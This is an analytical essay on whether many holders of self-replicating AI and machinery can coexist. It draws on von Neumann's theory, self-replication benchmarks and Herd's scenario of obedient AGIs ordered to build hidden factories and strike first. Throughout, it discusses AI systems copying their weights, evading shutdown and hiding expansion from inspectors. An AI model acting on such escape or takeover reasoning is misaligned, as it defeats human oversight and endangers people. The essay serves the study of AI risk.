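# Whether a world of many self-replicating AI systems can stay stable, and whether their spread can be monitored

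## What self-replication and a multipolar future mean

A self-replicator is a system, such as a living cell, that can make working copies of itself that can also replicate. Engineers have worked on self-replicating machines since the 1940s, mostly in theory, and in the past few years researchers have watched AI systems copy themselves from one computer to another in tests. Nobody has yet built a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials. If AI systems learn to do both, and many parties control such systems, the balance of power between them could shift quickly and unnoticed.

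Suppose a hundred holders (states, firms, groups, people or AI systems that control a capability for self-replication) have agreed on limits and inspect one another's factories and data centres. One holder secretly ships some robots, a small power plant and a stock of computer chips to an unmonitored site, such as a disused mine or an asteroid, and orders the machines to multiply. This is a rogue replicator, meaning a self-replicator that spreads against the rules or wishes of the other powers, whether on its own initiative or on its owner's orders. The other ninety-nine holders face only a few machines if they find the site early, but may face more than they own between them if they find it late. Some writers conclude that no balance among many holders can last, while others think that deterrence, bargaining and shared defence could keep the peace.

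### Copying software and building machines

In software replication, an AI system copies its model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, onto other computers along with the programs that run it. These programs include the harness, the code through which a model issues commands and uses tools. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines the result as a complete, functional replica that the system sets up on other machines without human supervision. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) also requires the replica to have the same functionality as the original, which excludes the easier task of installing a different, freely available model on a spare server.

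*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the system must break into the target computer, copy its weights and harness there, and get the copy running. The paper also separates the capability to replicate from the propensity to do so. Both the break-in and the propensity matter a great deal for an AI system that has escaped its owner's control. They matter less in the case of the hundred holders, because a holder can supply the computers and order the system to replicate.

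RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, smuggling out the weights, getting a replica to run on new computers, and persisting there for long periods. Every running copy needs chips and electricity, so software can replicate only onto existing computers that the system can reach by theft, rental or its owner's permission.

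Physical replication, in which machines build more of their own kind from raw materials and energy, removes that ceiling, at least in principle. The machines need suitable ore or rock, a power source, and a complete set of tools, including the tools that make the tools. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) works through these needs for a spacecraft of less than 100 kilograms, which would have to harvest material, turn it into its own systems, generate power and control the process. The paper estimates that such a probe could reproduce about 70% of its own mass with technology available then or soon after. The first probe would carry the microchips for its copies.

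Seventy per cent is further from full self-replication than it sounds, because a body without a controller doesn't work. A probe that carries fifty sets of chips can have at most fifty working descendants. Designs for self-replicating factories on the Moon have a similar gap, since they need remote operation at the start and periodic supplies from Earth, according to *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023). Ellery (2022) is more hopeful in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*. His group has 3D-printed electric motors, but printing neural-network circuits from materials found in asteroids was still a proposal. Without a local source of computing, the growth of any hidden factory depends on chips from outside.

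### From von Neumann to AI agents

The theory goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who lectured on it in 1948 and 1949. He began from a puzzle. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that each generation of machines must be simpler than the one before. Living things plainly break that rule. His solution, in the lectures that appeared in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, uses three devices and a description:

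- A, a constructor, builds any machine X from a coded description of it, written φ(X), and consumes the description as it works.
- B, a copier, duplicates any description.
- C, a controller, makes B duplicate φ(X), makes A build X from one of the copies, then ties X to a remaining copy and cuts the pair loose.

Now let X be the machine A + B + C itself. The starting system, (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), produces another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C). If B makes one extra copy of the description, the parent keeps a description too, and one complete machine has become two. The system uses the description twice, as instructions for the constructor and as plain text for the copier, so the description never has to contain a description of itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early work, treats this double use as the fundamental part of the design.

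Von Neumann then added any further machine D to the description. Each generation makes a D as well as a copy of itself, so a self-replicating factory could in principle also make solar panels or weapons. A random error in the part of the description that covers D passes to all later copies, while an error in the part that covers A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. He also thought that above a critical size, probably millions of simple parts, machines building machines could become "explosive". But he assumed an unlimited supply of ready-made parts within reach and put off the question of fuel, so his result was about logic and left mining, refining and power supply to engineers.

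Self-replication came first in software, which can copy itself without gathering materials or building parts. In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first experiments with self-copying numbers on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The numbers spread along a one-dimensional strip, mutated and competed. Physical designs followed in the space programme. A NASA summer study of 1980 outlined a lunar factory that would copy itself from lunar resources. In the same year Robert Freitas designed a self-replicating payload for a starship, a 450-tonne factory with thirteen kinds of equipment, from mining excavators to assembly robots.

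A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onward. The physicist Frank Tipler used the idea to argue that extraterrestrial civilisations do not exist, since a single one that launched such probes would have filled the Galaxy with them by now. Ellery estimates that with two offspring per probe, 24 generations would yield about 424 billion probes in roughly a million years, nearly all of it spent travelling. His later paper, *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), describes a hypothesis in which wary civilisations explore quietly with such probes until they come into conflict over resources, and the most advanced one prevails. This is the same worry as in the case of the disused mine, on a galactic scale.

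These designs lacked an AI capable of running them. Borgue and Hein judged in 2020 that AI could not yet manage a large self-replicating operation, and expected some functions to stay under control from Earth. AI has advanced considerably since. By 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) acquire resources and evade shutdown. Until then, the literature on self-replicating software had developed largely separately from the literature on self-replicating machinery in space. An actor with both capabilities would have a description that can be copied in minutes and machinery that can build from it, which are the two halves of von Neumann's scheme.

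### How copies add up

If every machine in a population takes part in making more, the population grows exponentially:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

N₀ is the number at the start, t is the time elapsed, and T is the doubling time, which is how long a population or productive capacity takes to double. With a doubling time of one year, one hidden factory becomes 1,024 after ten years and about a million after twenty.

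For the first ten of those years, the enterprise is less than a thousandth of its eventual size. It therefore matters how large or active a replicator must be before a given monitoring system would notice it (the detection threshold). If the other holders can't detect fewer than a thousand factories, they get their first warning after ten years, and the number of factories doubles with each further year they hesitate.

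The formula applies to the other holders as well. If they start with a thousand factories and also double every year, they keep their thousand-to-one lead for as long as both sides keep growing. The hidden holder catches up only if its doubling time is shorter or the others hold back, perhaps because they are keeping to an agreement that it has broken. The formula also stops predicting the growth of any real population once ore, power, chips or room to expand runs out.

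### One power or many

A multipolar world has several independent powers, none of which can dictate to the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, use the term more narrowly, for a future shaped by several superintelligent AI systems rather than one. In the case of the hundred holders, the powers may instead be governments or companies with people still in charge, so a conclusion about one kind of world may not hold in the other. Proliferation is the spread of replication capability to more holders or more places, and it makes either kind of world more crowded.

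The alternative to a multipolar future is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton might be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code, if everyone followed it and could enforce it. Many independent groups can pursue their own aims within a singleton.

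Bostrom's definition is so broad that a hundred holders would arguably create a singleton by treaty if they set up an inspection agency strong enough to find and stop any cheat, including the strongest member. "Balance of power" and "singleton" are then two ends of a range, and some proposals for keeping the peace are well towards the singleton end. Under the same definition, a world government is not a singleton if independent space colonies lie within reach of Earth.

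Whether many powers can coexist depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend successfully. The balance can shift depending on how much the two sides spend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe an attacker and a defender who both search the defender's network for flaws. If each finds one flaw, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker gets in, but a defender who can afford to find and repair nearly all the flaws keeps the attacker out.

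Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, complicates any such estimate. The machines at a hidden site could become more capable as they multiply, but the growth formula includes only their number. A holder with fewer machines might still win if its machines were much more capable.

### Why obedient machines do not settle the matter

Much AI safety research aims to build intent-aligned systems, which reliably do what their controller wants, whether or not the controller's aims are good. Success would remove the danger of an AI system spreading against its owner's wishes, but an owner could still order it to spread. Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* starts from the problem that an obedient system will hide, multiply and attack if told to.

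A system that cared about people in general might refuse such an order, but that helps only if every holder builds its systems that way, including the holder who is planning an attack. Obedience also opens another route to a singleton, because the leading holder could order a pivotal act, a single action that durably stops others from building or using dangerous AI. This might look to the other ninety-nine holders much like the attack it was meant to prevent.

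### What "inherently unstable" can mean

Claims that a multipolar world is unstable vary widely in strength. The strongest is that such a world is certain to fail eventually. Herd comes close to this when he discusses a handful of superintelligent systems under government control. He thinks humanity could survive such a world, "but not indefinitely", unless somebody finds new ways to coordinate. If the yearly risk of breakdown stays constant, the chance of survival does fall towards zero. It reaches 50% after 69 years at a 1% yearly risk, and after almost 700 years at 0.1%. But if the risk began at 1% and halved every year, the chance of breakdown over all future time would be about 2%. A claim of eventual failure therefore assumes that nobody can keep pushing the risk down. Anyone who makes it also has to explain why a singleton would do better, since a singleton faces a yearly risk of internal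 revolt. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and other security technologies might let a singleton suppress every internal challenge.

Others may mean that a multipolar world would probably fail within years or decades. This version matters most to anyone now deciding policy, and evidence can count against it. Judging it requires a view on doubling times, detection thresholds and the number of holders. The nuclear standoff is some evidence that a small group of armed powers can last for decades, though as Herd points out, it has had only nine participants.

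Another claim is that such a world is unstable only if the technology turns out a certain way. Herd quotes a version from Eli Tyre, who says the need for a pre-emptive pivotal act depends on whether conflict between powerful AI systems is decided by a technology that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that somebody can develop and deploy cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds these assumptions very reasonable, but a reader can accept the conditional and still doubt them. If they are wrong, such a world is not "inherently" unstable, because better sensors or cheaper defences could make the same hundred holders safe from one another.

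## The case that no balance among many replicators lasts

The most direct argument that a world of many holders will fail comes from *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, which Herd published in August 2024. In outline it runs as follows:

1. The first artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human abilities) will follow orders. Herd expects this partly because obedience looks easier to engineer than good values, and partly because people who run AI projects like power.
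2. AGI spreads. An early holder could prevent this only by sabotaging rival projects and then watching everyone, which might fail or lead to nuclear war. The early holders hesitate, more parties acquire AGI, and their systems become capable of recursive self-improvement.
3. Some holder orders its system to hide and grow. The system sets up self-replicating factories out of sight, underground if need be, or far from Earth.
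4. Hidden production yields new weapons. The system uses its factories to make itself more intelligent, and goes on inventing ways to attack until one will work at a cost its owner accepts.
5. The first to strike probably wins, and the outcome is extinction or a permanent dystopia.

Some of the weapons Herd considers are crude, such as drones carrying explosives to rival data centres, or forged messages that trick nuclear powers into launching. He reasons that setting off an explosion by surprise is easier than stopping one.

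In a separate discussion, Herd considered a hundred holders whose systems could each destroy everything, with the other ninety-nine ready to combine against any that tried. He expected this arrangement to last a few years at most. In his view, nuclear deterrence has worked because only states hold the weapons, and states have a great deal to lose. Deterrence also requires knowing who attacked, and a hundred holders who can all invent new weapons might strike anonymously or frame a rival. Even if they all agreed to build no weapons, each would have reason to work out how to build some quickly.

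This forecast is more consistent than it seems with his later view that a world with only a handful of such systems might last for a time. Suppose that each holder has the same small, independent chance every year of making a bid for control. If a hundred holders have an even chance of getting through three years, the yearly chance per holder is about 0.23%, and nine such holders have an even chance of getting through 33 years. This calculation treats every attempt as fatal, but much depends on whether the other holders can find and stop one. It also treats all holders alike. Herd worries that AGI will eventually reach "teenagers and other malcontents", who may strike for no good reason, so the hundredth holder could be much more dangerous than the ninth.

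### What the weapons would have to be like

The conditions on weapons that Herd quotes from Eli Tyre come from *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, which examines them one at a time. They include the offence-defence balance and how far intelligence can make up for numbers. Tyre imagines two AI systems, one scoring 100 on some scale of intelligence and the other 150, fighting with fleets of drones, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent system needs to break even. If it needs only a few, the side with more factories wins. If it needs thousands, a small hidden site with a more intelligent system could beat everybody.

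Tyre also considers how hard a weapon is to acquire. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but few states have them because they require scarce uranium and a difficult development process. Tyre sees very little hope that the world could prevent their spread or use if anyone could make them from common materials.

Tyre expects some weapon to meet the conditions because an attacker can choose how to attack, while a defender has to stop every kind of attack. If there were twenty ways to attack, and the defence had an independent 95% chance of holding against each, it would hold against all twenty only 36% of the time. Tyre also thinks a balance reached by luck would not last, because each new generation of AI systems would discover further technologies, and each time the balance could fail.

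One reader objected that by this reasoning Russia should have crushed Ukraine, since it too could choose among many avenues of attack. German submarines came close to cutting off Allied shipping in the Atlantic, and Germany still lost the war. Tyre admits to being uncertain about this. One possible answer is that aggressors usually want to conquer a country rather than annihilate it, whereas AI systems might fight to prevent any future competition. Even so, the argument has a gap, as the submarine example shows. A weakness on one front has to be serious enough to end the war, or the defender can respond on the others. A rogue replicator also needs a weapon that a small, secret factory can make, possibly with smuggled chips.

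Steven Byrnes reached a similar conclusion through a different argument in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* According to Herd's essay, Byrnes is concerned with misaligned systems that attack early and without restraint, mainly by provoking a full nuclear exchange before societies have hardened their networks. Byrnes also writes that out-of-control systems would have advantages over good ones because they can steal, lie and cause pandemics or blackouts, and don't have to coordinate with different groups of people. That passage is from his introduction to the safety of brain-like AGI, and Max Ra quotes it in a comment.

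Herd thinks this is less likely than his own scenario, because he expects obedience to mostly work and the first holders of AGI to avoid apocalyptic orders. Better alignment research would reduce the danger Byrnes describes, but it might increase the one Herd describes if reliable obedience encouraged more parties to acquire AGI.

### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

Herd compares the situation to a single-round prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a prisoner's dilemma, attacking is the better choice whatever the others do, so everyone attacks, although all would have preferred peace. His argument doesn't need attacking to always be the better choice, and that assumption is probably wrong for most holders.

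The alternative is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which peace is the best outcome for everyone and a player attacks only out of fear that somebody else will. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses one to describe the choice between limited and total war. Here is a version for rival holders, with invented payoffs:

| | Nobody else strikes | Somebody else strikes |
|---|---|---|
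| Wait | 6 | 0 |
| Strike | 4 | 1 |

A holder that strikes while the others are peaceful gets 4, less than the 6 it would get from peace, because war destroys things it wanted. If the others are going to strike anyway, it gets 1 by joining the fight and 0 by waiting. Swapping the 6 and the 4 would turn the table into a prisoner's dilemma.

Let q be the chance that at least one other holder strikes. Waiting is worth 6(1 − q) on average and striking is worth 4(1 − q) + q, so striking pays once q exceeds 2/3. That sounds like a comfortable margin. But q rises quickly with the number of holders. If each of n − 1 rivals strikes with an independent chance p, then

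q = 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)

With 9 holders, q reaches 2/3 when p is about 13%, but with 100 holders p needs to be only about 1.1%. A holder in the larger group may therefore do better by attacking even if it trusts each of its rivals almost completely.

Changing the payoffs makes less difference than one might expect. A striker in a world of a hundred holders has ninety-nine others to defeat, so perhaps the payoff for striking a peaceful world should be 0 instead of 4. The threshold for q then rises to 6/7, but the chance per rival needed to reach it with a hundred holders rises only to 1.9%. The incentive to strike first disappears if a pre-emptive strike is useless to a holder whose rivals are about to attack. One way to achieve this is to give every holder forces that survive a first blow, which is the idea behind deterrence.

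The assumption of independence matters more. If a single false alarm would frighten all the rivals at once, the average chance per rival has to be higher than 1.1%, up to 2/3 if they always act together. Such a group would be calm most of the time but occasionally in great danger.

Which table describes real holders depends on what they want. Herd has argued that someone who cares mostly about the very long run loses little, by their own values, if they wreck the present and then control everything that follows. For such a person the prisoner's dilemma is the right model, and there may be no later round in which the losers can retaliate. Most governments and companies presumably care about the next few decades, which would be better for them if AI made everybody much richer. When a reader of Herd's essay suggested sharing this growing wealth, Herd agreed that doing so would reduce the urge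 to strike first and might keep a small group of holders stable.

A mixture of the two types may be the most realistic case. Suppose that 1% of holders would attack regardless. With 9 holders, the chance that at least one of a holder's 8 rivals is of this type is under 8%. With 100 holders it is 63%, just short of the point at which peaceful holders should attack as well. If each holder also allows a 0.2% chance that any given peaceful rival will attack out of fear, the figure reaches 70%, which passes that point, so the fear of attack gives peaceful holders a reason to attack. Herd's conclusion can therefore hold even if the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, provided that there are many holders and that a first strike offers some protection. In an assurance game, unlike a true prisoner's dilemma, reassurance can help, because anything that makes peaceful intentions visible lowers q.

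### Why promises may not help

Holders who all prefer peace could try to negotiate an agreement. Goldstein's paper explains why they might fail, using a model in which two sides divide a pot of resources or fight over it, and fighting destroys part of the pot. If each has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, each expects to get 40% of the original pot from war, so any division that gives each side at least 40% is at least as good for both. Such a division always exists if the two sides agree on their chances of winning. If each thought its own chance was 70%, each would expect 56% from war, and no division could satisfy both. Hidden factories encourage such disagreement, and an owner can't correct it without revealing them.

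A commitment problem can start a war even when both sides know everything. It arises when relative power is about to shift. Suppose the two sides will divide ten such pots, one a year, and a war in the first year would destroy a fifth of the total and give the winner the rest. After that year, one side's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 10%. Fighting at once is worth 4 pots on average to the declining side. If it waits, the rising side can offer it the whole first pot. In each of the nine later years, the rising side has no reason to give it more than 0.08 of a pot, which is what it could then expect from a war. Waiting therefore brings the declining side only 1.72 pots. The rising side would promise more to avoid a war now, but nothing would hold it to the promise later.

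Goldstein applies this to AI systems and humanity, who differ far more than two rival holders would, but the mechanism requires only that relative strength will change and that nobody can enforce the agreement. One example in the paper is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to prevent such a change. Goldstein also notes an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that rational parties can often bargain their way through a gradual shift, so sudden shifts are the dangerous ones. Rivals would experience a hidden replicator's gradual growth as a sudden shift, because its factories may have been doubling for ten years before the other holders find them and revise their estimate of its power.

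A further difficulty with agreements about replication is that some bargains themselves shift power, as when two countries dispute high ground that would give either a decisive military advantage. Goldstein expects any deal over an AI system's right to improve itself to do the same. A treaty on how many self-replicating factories each holder may build would also shift power, because a holder who is allowed more factories this year can use the power they bring to demand more next year.

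*Who's Driving?* (2025) warns that the perception that a rival is progressing towards AGI could prompt a pre-emptive strike, even if the shift is not real. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* adds that people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive, which gives states a reason to act before they are sure.

All this suggests that a period of rapidly changing power is hard to survive, but not that many powers can never coexist. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that the unstable period cannot last, because any group able to disable the others' forces with little retaliation would do so to secure its position. Yet its author guesses that there is a 25% chance of a multipolar outcome that lasts until at least the end of the century, a 17% chance of domination by one nation, and a 58% chance of catastrophe. In most of the multipolar scenarios, the powers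 escape the commitment problem by giving up some of their independence, either pooling their AI projects or letting AI systems enforce a treaty.

### If the first strike wins, why not strike early?

A reader of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* pointed out that two of Herd's premises are in tension. Herd argues that a pivotal act would be too difficult for the first holders of AGI, but also that whoever attacks first will probably win. A successful first attack that stops anyone else from building AGI is a pivotal act. If the tenth holder could carry one out, it should be at least as feasible for the first, who has fewer rivals. Otherwise, an attacker may win a war and still face new competitors soon afterwards.

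Herd conceded that the same capabilities serve both purposes, but replied that the worst holder may be the first to use them. Even a successful act may be bloody, so decent people put it off while more ruthless ones do not, and a good person's first order to an AGI is not to build a hidden army. This reply rescues the argument, which now depends on the early holders being restrained and at least one later holder being unrestrained, rather than on a late attack being easier than an early one. The more holders there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be unrestrained.

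After the discussion, he also came to think that the first group or groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, despite the risk. If so, there would never be a hundred holders, and the danger would come earlier, from the attempt itself. Another reader doubted that anyone would attempt one, because it would involve breaking into other countries' computers and perhaps injuring people, companies generally obey the law, and a government would be unsure how close its rivals were. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argues that the case for forcibly shutting down all other projects is flawed and that institutions harm themselves by adopting the idea. If a laboratory is known to be planning such an act, every other holder's estimate of q in the payoff table rises.

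Herd would prefer that the first holders declare a moratorium and enforce it with as little violence as possible. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd also hopes that governments will notice what AGI means for national security and slow its spread, perhaps with China's cooperation.

### Losing the balance without a war

Even if every holder keeps the peace, the balance can still fail if some grow faster than others. Suppose two holders start at equal size. One puts everything into making more machines and doubles every year, while the other uses part of its output for its citizens and doubles every 1.1 years. After 11 years the first is twice as large as the second. After 110 years, if there is still room to expand, it is about a thousand times as large, and most of the machines belong to the holder that gave the least priority to anything besides making more of them.

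The economist Robin Hanson worked out this kind of selection for space settlement. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models probes that land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and launch further probes. A probe travels a distance x between oases, and T is the time from one generation to the next. The number of successful offspring per settlement, where there are still plenty of empty oases, is

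G = R / (C × A)

R is the resources left for launching probes, C is the resources each probe requires, and A is the number of probes that must set out for one to arrive. Settlers at the leading edge of the expansion choose the strategy that maximizes x/T while keeping G at 1 or more.

The reason is competition. If settlers at the edge had more than one surviving descendant each, some could give up a little of that growth to launch earlier or fly further, and they would become the new edge. This process stops only when each settlement grows enormously, uses all that growth to launch probes, and on average places just one that survives. Any group that keeps resources for other purposes falls behind. *The Great Filter*, another of Hanson's essays, argues more simply that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or decline to replicate become outnumbered.

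Hanson says his result requires that settlers differ in their values, or that their values can change, and that they have the autonomy to act on them. Property rights in unclaimed oases must also go unenforced, and the process must run long enough for selection to outweigh the intentions of whoever began it. The programmer Wei Dai suggested that selection pressure might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors mostly untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long but said that somebody would have to build a model to find out.

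He has been firmer about the remedy, writing that nobody can take over evolution in the long run "short of a unified control over the universe" (Hanson, 2003), which amounts to a singleton. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. An agreement among a hundred holders to limit growth would be such coordination, but it has to bind all of them, because a single exempt holder gains on the rest for as long as the limits last.

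One reply is that machines need not evolve as animals do. Living things mutate because their copying is imperfect, while a digital system can compare several copies of its instructions and correct any that differ. It can also check each copy against a short numerical fingerprint of the original. With a good 256-bit fingerprint, about one in 10^77 randomly damaged copies would pass, so an undetected error would be practically impossible even among Ellery's 424 billion probes, provided the machinery that runs the test works properly. A holder could then send out descendants that keep its goals exactly.

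Exact copying prevents mutation, but selection doesn't need new mutations if the holders were different to begin with. Copying preserves the greedy holder's goals as faithfully as the generous holder's, and the greedy holder's systems still double faster. Exact copying also rules out improvement, so a holder that relies on it could fall behind rivals that are improving their machines. But if a holder lets its systems redesign themselves, it may not fully understand their successors, and fingerprints can't confirm that a new design has kept the old goals.

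A better reply combines faithful copying with patience. A generous holder can instruct its probes to expand as fast as anyone else's and to start using resources for other things only when nothing is left to claim. The extra instructions would take up a tiny part of a probe's memory. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years. This works only because the expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies anyone can ever reach, so the race ends before a tiny disadvantage can become a large one.

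Fewer generations would weaken selection further. *Space races* observes that Hanson's settlers move in short hops, so selection acts over many generations, whereas settlement over long distances needs few. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an extreme case, a proposal in which one solar system supplies enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy.

The patient strategy depends on being able to keep what one has claimed. Hanson's model assigns each oasis to whoever arrives first and leaves out differences in how hard it is to defend. If an oasis were easy to take by force, a patient holder could never safely stop putting resources into weapons while any rival remained.

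## The case that many powers can keep each other in check

A reader argued to Herd that in a world with a hundred holders of AGI, ninety-nine could restrain any one, and Herd replied with the forecast that such a world would last a few years at most. In the reader's proposal, most governments and perhaps some companies and rich individuals would have an obedient AGI, and everybody else could rent a version that limited the values they could give it. The majority would resist any attack and stop anyone from building a system likely to attempt one. The systems would have almost perfect information about each other's strength, so the weaker side in a dispute would give way without a fight. The reader wanted no system to have more than half of the total power, and preferably none to have more than a fifth.

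The proposal relies on policing alone. A plural world could also make attacks unprofitable, negotiate, trade and build better defences.

### Ninety-nine against one

Suppose that strength simply adds up, and that one holder has a share s of the total. The others can beat it if the fraction of them that joins the fight, measured by strength, is larger than

f = s / (1 − s)

A holder with half of all the power can resist unless all the others unite against it. If it has only a fifth, just over a quarter of the remaining power is enough to defeat it, so the others can win even if some of them are slow, frightened or corrupt. If a hundred holders have equal power, any two can defeat any other.

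Acting early matters more than getting everyone to join. Suppose a power starts with 1% of total strength and doubles its strength relative to the others every year. It matches half of the others' combined strength after 5.6 years and all of it after 6.6. If only half of the others are willing to fight, persuading the rest to join gives the coalition one more year to act, whereas noticing the growth two years sooner gives it two more years.

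Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects such coalitions to form. He compares competition among AGIs to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which land brings cities, which bring science and soldiers, which bring more land. A player who gets ahead of the computer's empires usually stays ahead. Human opponents can foresee this and combine against the leader, who could beat any one of them but not several at once. Millidge expects "a somewhat stable AGI oligopoly" unless growth is extremely fast or the first AGI wins outright before its rivals catch up.

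Millidge admits that games make coalitions look easier than they are, because players can talk instantly and care mostly about winning. Real coalitions have failed even against rivals everyone could see. *Collections* (2023) describes how Samnites, Etruscans and Gauls combined against Rome in the war of 298–290 BC and lost. The Greek powers in Italy then invited in King Pyrrhus, who also lost, and Rome dominated the peninsula. After such a defeat, smaller powers do better by accommodating the winner than by resisting it. Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries is a better precedent for the hundred holders. Millidge thinks its states could by then run huge empires without falling apart, and that rival coalitions were their main constraint.

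Herd objects that an AI system doesn't need allies. A would-be dictator has to recruit thousands of people, and others notice and organise against him. An AI system can copy itself and operate any number of robots, so the majority would have to catch every attempt at secret expansion, anywhere with a source of energy. He still accepts that several AGIs could stably hold each other back, and wants more work on how.

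*All Watched Over* (2026) argues that developers should distribute power from the start in how they make and deploy AI, because centralised means may never lead to a decentralised future. If so, Herd's preferred plan, in which the first holders enforce a moratorium on everyone else, could be hard to reverse.

### Making attack a bad bet

After the IRA tried to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in 1984, it declared that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. Security writers call this the defender's dilemma. David Bianco, a computer security specialist, has described the reverse, an "attacker's dilemma", in which an intruder has to escape notice at every stage of an operation but the defender needs to notice the intruder only once.

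A holder with a hidden factory would face the attacker's dilemma for years. If each monthly inspection had an independent 10% chance of finding the site, the chance of finding it within two years would be 92%. Growth also makes hiding harder. Richard Bejtlich, another security specialist, pointed out in 2009 that bigger computer break-ins are more likely to be noticed. Human staff may also leak secrets, as Edward Snowden did about American surveillance, though a factory run entirely by machines would remove that risk.

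Detection may not have to be certain to deter cheating. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied a similar problem in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, which concerns calculations that several parties carry out together without trusting one another. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that everyone followed the rules or that some would break them in any way they could. Aumann and Lindell introduced a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid detection. Their "deterrence factor" is the minimum chance that the honest parties will detect cheating. If this chance is high enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, a system can be secure in practice even though cheating remains possible.

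The same reasoning applies to a holder considering a secret attack. Let G be its gain if the attack succeeds and L its loss if the others catch and punish it, both compared with staying at peace. In the payoff table for the assurance game, q was the chance of an attack by somebody else. Here it is the chance that the others catch and punish the attacker before it wins. On average the attack is worth

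(1 − q) × G − q × L

which is negative when

q > G / (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, any q above 50% makes the attack unprofitable. If the gain is ten times the loss, q has to exceed 10/11, or about 91%. If it is a hundred times the loss, q has to exceed about 99%.

These thresholds are hard to meet because q is the chance that an attack is both detected and punished. With a 95% chance of detecting an attack and a 95% chance of then punishing it, q is only 90.25%, just below the threshold for G = 10L. If there is a 15% chance that the factory is somewhere nobody inspects, more inspections elsewhere cannot raise q above 85%. Punishment after the attacker has won may not deter it at all, because an attacker who keeps a gain of 10L comes out ahead even if it is sure to lose L.

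A holder that is already prospering in peace is much easier to deter, because it would gain less from victory (G) and lose more from failure (L), which lowers the threshold that q has to exceed. Suppose that total victory is worth 110 to a holder, peace 10 and ruin 0. G is then 100, L is 10, and q has to exceed 91%. If peace were worth 50, G would fall to 60, L would rise to 50, and q would only have to exceed 55%.

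The calculation assumes that a holder weighs its chances and acts on what it believes them to be. The others can keep it uncertain by keeping the exact capabilities of their sensors secret, as long as they reveal enough to frighten it. No value of q deters a holder that attacks out of spite or doesn't mind ruin, so the majority would still have to stop such holders by force.

### Bargains and mergers

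Another reader told Herd that the hundred holders would immediately merge. The reader argued that war is wasteful, so there is always a deal that beats fighting, and that slightly better information technology would make the holders transparent enough to each other to agree on one.

A merger could solve the commitment problem that makes shifting power dangerous. In the earlier example of two sides dividing ten pots, the declining side fights because it expects 4 pots from war and only 1.72 from waiting. If both sides gave control in the first year to a joint AI system that would give each of them 5 pots, each would get more than the 4 it expects from war. Neither would have to rely on the other's promises, because the joint system would make the later decisions. Millidge suggests a similar bargain on a larger scale, in which AGIs share out the universe in proportion to their power on Earth.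 Such a deal is possible because they may want energy and materials for their own sake, not just to have more than their rivals.

Herd doubts that there is always a better deal, because a holder who cares mostly about the very long run loses little by fighting. The bargaining model shows how much this matters. Let c be the fraction of the total that war would destroy, and let p₁ and p₂ be each side's estimate of its own chance of winning. A division that both prefer to war exists only if

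(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − c) < 1

If war would destroy 20% of what the two sides care about, they can still reach a deal when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 124%. If war would destroy only a thousandth, the estimates can't add up to more than about 100.1%. Two patient holders would therefore have to agree almost exactly on each side's chance of winning, and a hidden factory makes that unlikely.

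Herd also doubts that agreements could be enforced, because a system that agrees to a fair division today may have changed itself by the time it has to honour the agreement. In older work on cooperation between AI systems, the systems would read each other's source code, which Herd thinks is no use for systems based on neural networks. In the discussion of Ngo's *distributed vs centralized agents*, Wei Dai raises the possibility that agents with different values could all adopt a compromise set of values. Ngo replies that even agents with identical values may not trust each other, since neither can be sure that the other shares its values, and each would then rather control the resources itself. Wei Dai adds that after many years, theorists still have no good account of how advanced agents with different values would coordinate.

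Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* goes further and suggests that the obstacle is mathematical. Two AI systems might settle any dispute if each could prove that the other would cooperate, but attempts to build such systems run into the limits on self-reference that Gödel and others discovered. This overstates the theorems, which rule out a consistent system that can prove everything about itself. Two parties need to prove much less than that to make a deal.

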